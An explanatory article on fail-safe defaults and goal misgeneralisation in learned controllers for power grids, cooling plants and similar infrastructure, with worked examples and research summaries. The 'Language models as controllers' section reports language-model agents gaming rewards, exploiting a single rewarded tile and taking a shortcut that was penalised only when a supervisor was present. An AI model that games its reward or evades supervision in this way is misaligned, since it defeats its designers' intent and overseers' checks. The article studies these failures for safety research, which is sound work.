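# Fail-safe defaults for AI systems with learned objectives in critical infrastructure

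## Learned controllers, critical infrastructure and the idea of a safe state

A fail-safe default is the action or state that a system adopts automatically when something is wrong or unknown. Elevator brakes clamp when the power fails, and a railway signal shows red when its circuit breaks. Critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, transport networks, water supplies and industrial plants that a society cannot do without for long, has relied on such defaults for more than a century. Engineers designed nearly all of them for machinery that follows written rules. Some of the software that now helps run infrastructure has instead learned its objectives from data, rewards or human feedback, and nobody wrote down in advance what it will do in every situation.

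A learned system works best when conditions resemble those in its training data. Infrastructure most needs a sound default during storms, equipment failures and sudden surges in demand, which are also the conditions that training data covers least.

### Programmed and learned control

A controller reads measurements and sends commands to equipment. In most large buildings, the controller of the chiller plant (the machinery that cools water for the air conditioning) follows rules that engineers wrote from experience and physics. One rule might start a second chiller when the demand for cooling passes a threshold. An engineer can read that rule, ask why the threshold was set at that level, and work out what the plant will do on a given afternoon.

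In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller at two sites, a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the written rules ran the plant on alternate days. Two chillers used more energy than one when demand for cooling was low and less when it was high, but the best combination of settings also depended on the weather and the condition of the machines, so it was hard to write rules that came close to it in all conditions.

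The learned controller followed a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into an action. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures. The reward, a number that scores each step, was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Reinforcement learning, the method used in the trials, looks for the policy with the largest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

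A learned objective is what a system in effect aims for, when it has acquired that aim from data, rewards or feedback, and it can differ from the reward. At the two sites, people wrote the reward by hand, but the controller acted on neural networks' predictions of energy use, so in practice it minimised predicted rather than actual energy use. The old rules had held many settings constant, and Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on those records often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone. Such networks scored well on historical data but were a poor guide to choosing between actions.

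Luo and colleagues therefore preferred to train on data from days when the learned controller was running the plant and had tried a wider variety of settings, although each such day added only about 300 examples. This choice shaped the training distribution, which is the range of situations a system learned from and how often each occurred. An out-of-distribution (OOD) situation is one unlike those in the training distribution, such as a heatwave hotter than any in a chiller plant's training data.

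The controller generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, all within fixed limits, and a group of separately trained networks predicted the consequences of each. For each quantity with a limit, it calculated a cautious estimate, μ + ασ, where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions and α sets the degree of caution. It dropped any action whose cautious estimate exceeded the limit. Suppose the networks predict a peak water temperature of 7.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and α is 2. The cautious estimate is 8.0°C, so the controller drops the action if the limit is 7.5°C, even though the average prediction is below it. From the remaining actions, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. In some steps it instead favoured actions for which the networks' predictions of energy use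 varied more, because trying them produced useful data.

The learned controller used 9% less energy than the written rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the controller met the 59 constraints on its own settings, but the 24 constraints on future sensor readings held only if the networks predicted correctly.

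That condition is the main difference from older practice. In conventional safety engineering, a team identifies hazards, writes requirements to address them and tests the product against those requirements. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the component should respond in some intermediate way to an input between two familiar examples. The assumption does not help with inputs beyond the familiar examples.

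### What can change

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution". The term covers several different events, and distinguishing between them helps when the system is a controller.

A controller's inputs may change while the plant still follows the same laws, as when a cooling plant meets record heat or a delivery drone whose vision system learned from daytime images flies at night. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The probability of the inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation of outputs to inputs, p(y | x), stays the same. Even a change in how often cases occur can raise the error rate when, as the National Academies put it, rare cases become more common, because training tends to improve accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare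 ones.

The system itself may also respond differently to the same command. Mineral scale and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchanger over months or years, and its efficiency falls until someone cleans it, then jumps back up. Sinha and colleagues gave the example of a drone whose motors and control surfaces slowly wear out until its learned model of its own flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

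Measurements may also stop reflecting what matters. When a single chiller runs, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe downstream should agree. At one plant in the cooling trials they had drifted apart, and recalibration then made the readings jump even though the water had not changed. A broader version of this problem can occur even when the instruments are accurate. Megawatts delivered may be a fair proxy for people's welfare on ordinary days but a bad one in a week when only some of those megawatts heat homes. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues a proxy that no longer matches the intended goal.

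These changes are detected in different ways. Record heat is visible in the data. A fouled heat exchanger shows up when someone compares predictions with results. A drifted sensor can yield readings that look normal, so a plant needs a second, independent measurement to catch it. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that a model may also fail on rare inputs when the distribution has not changed, because its training data contained too few of them.

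### Safe states, and machines that cannot stop

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable danger. For a train, this usually means standing still, and the railway air brake stops the train by default. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car carries its own reservoir of air. Pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, because the driver opens a valve or the train breaks in two and tears the hose, a valve on each car lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. In an earlier design, pressure in the pipe applied the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without any. George Westinghouse's redesign in the 1870s gave the most likely failure the same effect as the command to stop, without adding any intelligence to the system.

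Even this brake does not always keep a train safe. Its reservoirs leak, so a train left standing for hours also needs handbrakes. A train that stops in a burning tunnel has reached its default state but is still in danger. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings and on how long the system must stay in it.

An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight. Its safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away. Designers therefore make aircraft fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capacity. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, and it has duplicates of its critical instruments and control systems. A fail-operational design costs more than a fail-safe one and must meet stricter requirements, because the parts that still work must be good enough to complete the flight.

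Infrastructure includes both cases. A single transformer can usually disconnect itself and stay offline until an engineer arrives, but a whole grid cannot shut down without cutting off everyone who depends on it.

Building a fail-safe default requires first defining what counts as dangerous, and the cooling trials suggest that this is hard even when little is at stake. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily judge whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but that listing all the constraints beforehand, in a form a program could use, was very difficult. Some combinations of the managers' limits left no permitted action, and the limits were sometimes so tight that the old rule-based controller broke them too. The difficulty was in writing down what experts know from practice, which is unlikely to be easier for grid operators than for building managers.

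### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has had a learned system in direct control of data-centre cooling equipment since about 2017. At first the system only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. Google reported in 2016 that these recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in tests. The operators found that carrying them out took too much effort, and asked whether the system could act on its own. Gamble and Gao (2018) described the resulting system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks actions that minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where a local control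 system checks them and carries them out.

Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms. Two work before an action takes effect. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' constraints, and the local system then checks them again against its own. Two more run continuously, one to detect constraint violations and the other to maintain communication between the cloud and the plant. If the learned system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to what Gamble and Gao called a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment. The conventional rules serve as a fallback controller, a simpler and better-understood controller that takes over from the learned one. The operators can also override the system at any time.

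The designers also confined the system to a narrower range of operation than it might have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Savings still grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, measured against the plants' historical performance. Gamble and Gao did not publish how often the failover had triggered or how well it worked, so their account is good evidence of how a company arranged its safeguards but only weak evidence of how those safeguards perform.

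*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a controller that predicts outcomes and optimises over them may be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind and Google, called their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to it. The label makes little difference to the question of defaults, since in either case learned predictions determine what the equipment does and can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. It matters more that people chose the system's stated goal, energy use, and can measure it directly. A system that had inferred its goal from human feedback would be harder to check.

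The system appears to have stayed in service. In Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast episode recorded in early 2025, Pellerzi, a senior engineer on the construction side, said the company had used machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years. Pellerzi disclaimed expertise on the subject and estimated from memory that the savings were between 15% and 40%. Google's current sustainability page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9% as much energy on cooling and other overheads as on computing, but does not attribute any of this efficiency to learned control.

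Pellerzi also recalled watching the system turn down a chiller for no apparent reason. It later became clear that faster fans and pumps were providing the same cooling for less power, in anticipation of the weather two hours ahead. The action was sound, but for the first few minutes an operator would not have been able to tell it from a fault.

Cooling is also a low-risk setting in which to try this. A decision every five minutes is fast enough, and operators can fall back on the conventional rules that ran the same plant before the learned system was installed. Doing so uses some extra energy but has very few other drawbacks.

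### Where learned systems act and where they advise

Meta has a comparable controller. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a learned policy has directly set the airflow in one of its data-centre regions since 2021, cutting fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. By September 2024, the company was extending the method to other existing sites. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, partly to avoid the risk of learning on live equipment and partly to cover conditions that had never occurred. A simulator covers only the scenarios its builders can represent, so Meta's claim that this allowed training on "all possible scenarios" is too strong. The National Academies count the mismatch between simulation and reality among the main causes of distribution shift.

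Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) described AI as increasingly common in data-centre cooling, but warned that the published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in judging their own buildings. Driverless taxis also carry passengers and rely on learned components to recognise what is around them.

Recent public accounts of AI in the power grid mostly describe analysis and advice. US Energy Department officials quoted in Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) described AI that finds vulnerabilities and models how critical systems depend on one another. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though funding these tools does not mean they are allowed to open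 and close switches.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, says that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that as it displaces human labour, people will have fewer chances to intervene in real time. "AI" here covers far more than controllers, and a forecast that an operator may reject differs from a command that goes straight to a generator. But a system that gives advice can later be given control. Google's operators asked for automation because following good advice all day was tiresome, and operators elsewhere may well come to feel the same.

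### An invented grid controller

A hypothetical learned controller runs a regional grid that supplies 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for several hundred thousand homes along with their hospitals, shops and factories. The region has 20 districts that draw 50 MW each. Every few seconds the controller reads voltages, the power flowing on each line and the grid's frequency, which falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. It can reroute power by opening and closing switches, raise or lower generator output, and disconnect whole districts. Disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid is called load shedding.

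The controller learned in a simulator built from ten years of operating records. Its reward rose with every megawatt-hour delivered and fell with fuel costs and overloaded lines. The records include hot summers, failed generators and the loss of single lines, but no ice storm that brought down several lines within an hour.

Suppose a 150 MW generator fails and no reserve can replace it in time. The remaining plants supply 850 MW against a demand of 1,000 MW, and the frequency starts to fall. If it falls far enough, other generators will disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Cutting power to three districts restores the balance. The controller has trained on this situation many times, and it doesn't need a special default here.

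The right default is much less clear in the ice storm. Holding the last settings works only while demand and the condition of the lines stay the same. Disconnecting all 20 districts would protect the equipment but cut power to every heater and home ventilator in the region. Human operators could take over if they have time and can see what is going on. Even cutting off only three districts requires a choice that the controller was not trained to make. A district with a hospital draws the same 50 MW as a district of warehouses, and the reward counted them equally.

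## What a learned objective does outside its training data

The invented grid controller could fail in two ways during the ice storm. It could lose its competence because, with several lines down, its learned model of power flow no longer fits the network. It would then open switches that overload the remaining lines, and the frequency would swing. Or it could stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. The frequency would hold steady, no line would overload, and the damaged network would carry as many megawatt-hours as it could, but the controller would have cut off the districts where people most need heating.

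A wrong goal is harder to notice than a loss of competence. A grid already has relays that react to a bad frequency or an overloaded line, whatever the cause, but no meter in the control room measures how cold people's homes are. The controller's own score is high, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may flag the storm, but it cannot identify the controller's goal.

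Making the controller more competent can make this worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) repeats a warning from Ngo and co-authors that if training improves a system's capability in new situations without correcting its goal, the extra capability serves the wrong goal. An incompetent controller would probably set off alarms early in the storm and bring in the operators, while a competent one could leave a residential district without power for hours without triggering any alarms.

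### Why training data cannot settle the objective

Suppose the grid controller scores each outcome by a penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = a × (MWh not delivered) + b × (harm)

The weights a and b set how much each term counts, and harm, which covers injury and illness, is measured in an invented unit. Suppose also that throughout the ten years of records, every 100 MWh of undelivered electricity came with exactly 1 unit of harm, because outages were short and affected all kinds of district alike.

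One 300 MWh outage in those records caused 3 units of harm. Weights of (1, 0), which count only energy, give it a penalty of 300, and so do weights of (0, 100), which count only harm. The two pairs also give the same penalty as each other in every other case in the records, as does any pair (a, b) for which a + b/100 = 1, such as (0.5, 50).

Then a cold spell arrives, and the controller must choose between cutting four warehouse districts for an hour and cutting two residential ones.

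| | Option A: four warehouse districts | Option B: two residential districts |
|---|---|---|
| MWh not delivered | 200 | 100 |
| Harm | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty with weights (1, 0) | 200 | 100 |
| Penalty with weights (0, 100) | 100 | 500 |

The energy-only weights lead to B and the harm-only weights lead to A. Among the pairs that fit the records, the choice changes at (0.8, 20), where both options score 180. Another ten years of similar records would not narrow the range, but a single judgement from an operator about a case like this would. If the operator preferred A, that would rule out every pair in which b is 20 or less.

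A controller might choose B for either of two reasons. The designers of the invented grid rewarded saving megawatt-hours and left out harm, so their controller would be pursuing exactly the reward they gave it, and the mistake would be in the specification. If they had rewarded low harm instead, a controller could still have learned to save megawatt-hours, because doing so earned the maximum reward in training. Only the second case is goal misgeneralisation, but an engineer could not tell from the controller's training record which had occurred.

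*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about systems that answer questions. In its example, developers train a system to report on the weather by rewarding answers they judge correct. The system might honestly report what it believes, or it might predict which answer the developers would judge to be true. The two approaches give the same answers wherever the developers can check, but they can differ on whether the sun was shining at a station with no sunshine sensor. Harm in a cold home is similarly hidden from a grid's control room. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. It does not estimate how often training would go wrong.

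### The CoinRun experiments

The experimental evidence began with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent could still dodge enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end, to distinguish lost competence from a wrong goal.

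More varied training made the wrong goal less common, and fairly little variation was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels prevented the problem in the original experiments. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find them anywhere in the level. When the coin could be even a short distance from the wall, running to the wall did not always earn the reward.

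An agent can often succeed in tests even if it has learned the wrong objective. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. It often touched the coin because the coin lay in its path. A grid operator who reviewed a few storms that ended well could likewise conclude wrongly that a controller had learned the intended objective.

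Reading a policy sometimes exposes the problem before any test does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for learning policies as decision trees, which people can read. In a small grid environment where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the learned tree solved the task, but reading it showed that it had not captured the general aim of avoiding lava and finding the goal. An engineer could check the old chiller rules in the same way, but a tree that could run a regional power grid might be too large for anyone to read.

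### Predicting the goal from the training history

If the training data are consistent with several goals, something else must determine which one a system acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training history affects which goal an agent acquires. They trained agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents learned to seek a single object, such as a red cross. Others learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage, another. An agent received a reward of +1 for reaching its object and −0.1 for every other step.

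This produced 108 agents for the main analysis. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The agents had never had to choose between two such objects in training, so they might have behaved erratically.

In unfamiliar mazes, the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects, which nobody had chosen for them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players, so that the probability of the agent choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

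Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Of all the features, the cross mattered most and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they developed only a weak preference for the new feature.

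Brown and Young's model of this process, latent policy gradients, explains why. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object's value reaches 1. An agent trained on red crosses ends up valuing red at 0.5 and cross at 0.5. If it then trains on black crosses, the new goal starts at 0.5 because of its shape, so training adds only 0.5. Black rises to 0.25 and cross to 0.75, while red stays at 0.5. An agent trained only on black crosses would have valued black at 0.5, twice as much.

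The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses ten numbers to describe each agent, whose network has 4.8 million parameters. From the training history alone, it identified the object an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs that reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3% and 71.7% of pairs, respectively. These figures come from a model fitted to all 298 agents in a larger data set, which also included agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. But the model's error was barely higher on training histories that Brown and Young had held back.

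If the same mechanism operates in larger systems, it would be hard to correct a controller by training it further. A grid controller that had first learned to value delivered energy would already score well on a new reward for low harm, as long as harm and lost energy moved together in the data, so further training would give little weight to harm itself. Nobody has shown that the mechanism operates in larger systems. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of image-recognition networks and has no obvious equivalent in a table of voltages.

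An accuracy of 79% or even 88% is also too low for certification, but it could help engineers decide which unfamiliar situations to test first.

### Training on the cases that separate the goals

The direct remedy is to train on cases in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions. The data may already include such cases, but too few to affect what the system learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated when this can happen. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of training cases separates the intended goal from a substitute, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can score well enough for training to stop. For example, failing completely in 1% of cases lowers the average score by at most 0.01, and training may never make up that difference.

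Minimax-regret training tries to make those cases matter. Regret is the gap between the best score that any policy could achieve in a situation and the score that the current policy achieves there:

regret = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected score, θ is the situation, π is the current policy and π′ ranges over all possible policies. A second program, the adversary, searches for situations with high regret, and the policy trains on those. In the cold spell, a controller that chose option B would have a regret of 500 − 100 = 400 under the harm-only weights, so the adversary would keep selecting cold spells until the controller changed its choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum also scores within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of situations that were available to the adversary.

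The researchers tested practical regret-based training methods in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner, so it could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the agent could learn to go to the dish. In the third, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and could wrongly learn to collect more keys than it needed. Agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1%. The most advanced of them succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

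That result depended on knowing the best possible score for every maze, which a graph algorithm could calculate. When the same method had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze, because the agent rarely achieved high scores there by chance and the estimates were wrong. The adversary could select levels that distinguished the goals only if the training levels included some or it could create them by editing others.

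In ten years of grid records, a 10% share would mean a full year of emergencies, and even 1% would mean more than a month. These thresholds come from mazes and may be quite different for a grid, but they suggest that adding one historical ice storm to the records would probably not be enough. A simulator can produce as many storms as its builders want. In the cooling trials, the days with more varied settings served a similar purpose on a small scale.

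The bigger obstacle for the invented controller is the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed a reliable score for the true goal even in rare cases. If the score counts only megawatt-hours, option B is the best available action and has zero regret, so the adversary does not select the cold spell. Minimax regret can stop a system from learning the wrong goal when the reward is right, but it cannot add a harm term that the designers left out.

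### Rewards learned from people

When designers cannot write down a reward, a system can learn one from people's demonstrations or choices. In a simple version, the learned reward for a course of action is θ·φ, where φ lists its features and θ lists their weights. Training adjusts each weight according to the difference between how often the feature occurs in the demonstrations and how often it would occur under the current model.

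A feature that was absent throughout training never distinguishes one option from another, so its weight stays at its starting value. Suppose the grid's reward is learned from operators' choices in mild weather, and one feature counts homes colder than 10°C, which was always zero in that data. If the feature's weight started at zero, the reward will ignore freezing homes. If it started at a small random value, the reward may even favour them. A neural network usually has no separate weight for such a feature. It scores a new situation by the patterns it shares with familiar ones, which may be irrelevant.

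*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes both errors in robots that handle objects on a table. A robot that watches people keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, even though the people wanted to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class may assign an arbitrary value to modelling clay, which it has never seen.

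GIFT uses a language model to compare behaviour that people preferred with behaviour they did not, and to summarise the difference as an intention, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it is relevant to that intention. Without changing the learned reward, the system then treats a relevant object like its equivalent from training and an irrelevant one as a distraction. For example, modelling clay gets the value of a paintbrush, but a toothbrush does not, even though it resembles a paintbrush in name and shape.

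In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often each method picked the course of action the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% in two simpler tasks and by 20% in two harder ones. It also worked on a physical robot arm. The gain comes from the language model's general knowledge of what art supplies are, which was not in the demonstrations. A language model could likewise supply the knowledge that people in unheated homes are in danger, even if ten years of mild-weather records contain no example.

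But the intention has to be at the right level of abstraction. "Keep the power on" and "keep people safe" both describe an operator's behaviour on an ordinary day, but they lead to different choices in the cold spell. Amin and colleagues acknowledged that the level of abstraction varied unpredictably and that GIFT had no way to abstain when uncertain. They also gave it clean written descriptions of each object, which may not be available for a storm-damaged grid. Inverse reward design deals with uncertainty about the intention more directly, because it treats a written reward as incomplete evidence of what its designers wanted.

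### Language models as controllers

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests whether language models' knowledge of what people want makes them safer controllers than systems trained from scratch. It uses text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In five of them, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The other four test whether an agent copes with hazards or changed conditions, and in these the reward and the hidden score are the same.

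Çağatan and Zhao first tested four language models without further training. Their prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the objective. In the boat-race environment, where the agent should complete laps, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarded tile and had a hidden score of 12.66, against a possible 45 or so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the intended task and scored 48.42. In another environment, the agent could take a shortcut that was penalised only when a supervisor was present. All four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there.

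A good score could also be an accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as well as possible in an environment that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

The environment most relevant to out-of-distribution behaviour moves the lava that an agent has to avoid. Average scores ranged from −54.67 to −6.54, whereas a good agent would score about 40. GPT-5-mini's problem here was competence. In one run it went around the lava and reached the goal, but in another it misjudged its position and moved up while still directly below a lava tile.

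Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training largely solved the moved-lava problem, which was a failure of competence. In the boat race, however, it strengthened a wrong goal. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 while their hidden score ended near zero. They were already good enough to find the easy reward immediately, so they never tried the full circuit, and training had no successful laps to reinforce. More detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for randomness all failed to change this.

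Çağatan and Zhao raised the hidden score of an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from −9.06 to 21.96 by telling it to complete laps. That was still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without being told. None of the models they tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The problem with the training is more likely to last, because it arises whenever the easiest way to earn a reward differs from the intended one. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether the problem carries over to agents that write code or use tools.

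### Tests in simulated plants and grids

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) used four language models as agents to respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. An agent could start a spare pump, reduce production or change a target temperature, but it could not disable the plant's independent safety functions. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios.

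With a check on each proposed action, agents based on three of the models reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8. The type of check mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules examined the evidence, authority and procedures behind each action, and 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed its proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz suggested that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes. In four loss-of-cooling scenarios, they found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running.

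These results are useful evidence of the agents' competence but provide little evidence about their goals. The agents had to choose their diagnosis from a catalogue of known faults, so none of the scenarios was as unfamiliar as an ice storm is to the hypothetical grid controller. One type of check also simulated each action on an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. The benchmark counts every stop as a loss, although a stop often means the safety functions worked as intended. An agent that learned from such a score might learn to avoid protective shutdowns. The independent safety functions limit that danger here because the agent has no access to them.

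Other simulator studies also judge agents by physical results. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that correct violations of operating limits on standard test networks. The agents try each solution in isolation first, and it is undone automatically if it fails. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a compact language model that learned to control a simulated nuclear reactor from synthetic data. Its developers measured success by what the simulated reactor did, since a plausible-sounding answer can contain numbers that fail in practice. Such checks catch actions that break a physical limit, which neither option in the cold spell does.

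### How far the results carry over to infrastructure

The cold-spell arithmetic applies to any system that learns from data in which two quantities always move together, whatever the task or kind of network. The share of varied levels needed differed between tasks, with 2% enough in CoinRun and about 10% necessary in two of the mazes, so there is little reason to expect either figure to hold for a power grid.

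Grid simulators are more realistic than games. *RL2Grid* (2025) builds on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that includes limits on how much heat a line can take, how fast a generator can change its output and how soon a disconnected line can return to service. It also supplies realistic demand and generation data, but these represent ideal conditions. Training on such a simulator can teach a controller accurate physics but include few situations in which lost energy is a poor measure of human harm.

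How well a method performs also depends on what changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change: the starting situation, what the system observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and the paper's own gridworld experiments, no method did best under every kind of change. None of the studies it compared had tested a change in observations or in how actions are carried out.

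Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only the starting situation, while an ice storm can change nearly everything on the list at once. Fallen lines alter how the grid responds, ice on a sensor distorts its readings, and a frozen switch fails to carry out a command. A controller that passed a test like CoinRun's would have shown only that it could handle a change in the starting situation.

Infrastructure controllers also have protections that the game agents lacked. Google's cooling system, for example, has a measurable goal and written limits, which leave less room for an unintended goal. The protection is weaker where the measured quantity is only a stand-in for what people need.

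The CoinRun experiment's method is more applicable to the hypothetical grid controller than its numerical results are. Engineers could give the controller a few hundred simulated choices like the one between options A and B, varying who loses power while keeping the physical conditions the same, and see whether its decisions change. This would show with fairly little effort whether harm influences the controller's decisions. But someone would first have to quantify the harm, and the test would cover only the differences that engineers thought to vary.

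## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

Testing a controller on simulated choices between warehouses and homes can reveal a wrong objective before the controller enters service. Once it is running, a monitor has to check continually whether the controller can still be trusted. Most monitors do this at least partly by measuring how unfamiliar the current situation is.

### From a measurement to an alarm

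A monitor converts a measurement into a single number, called a score, and triggers a response if the score exceeds a threshold. The measurement can be the raw sensor readings, the internal activity of a neural network, the predictions of several networks or the way the plant responds to commands. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous situations but also causes more false alarms. The response may be a message to an operator, a handover to a fallback controller or a request for more training data.

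*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, divides detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the learned model. It needs little extra computing, but its reliability depends on that model. A wrapper is a separate algorithm around the model, which makes its results more independent, but engineers often have to build it for one particular model.

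In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) recommended that, before anyone chooses a detector, engineers write down the conditions in which the system has to work and think through how unknown events could show up in its task. On the invented grid, an engineer can predict that losing several lines to ice will change how power flows respond when a switch opens, even though nobody can predict which lines will fall. The engineer can then choose measurements that would reveal that change.

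### Distance, disagreement and conformal prediction

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

where x is the current reading and the xᵢ are the training readings. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how measurements vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average training reading and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each measurement varies and how much it varies with the others.

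Suppose the grid's monitor tracks outdoor temperature and electricity demand, which have a correlation of −0.8 in the records because people use more heating in the cold. A reading with temperature two standard deviations below average and demand two above scores 2.1. If demand is instead two standard deviations below average, the score is 6.3, although each value is still only two standard deviations from its average. Low demand in severe cold could mean that lines are down and homes have lost power.

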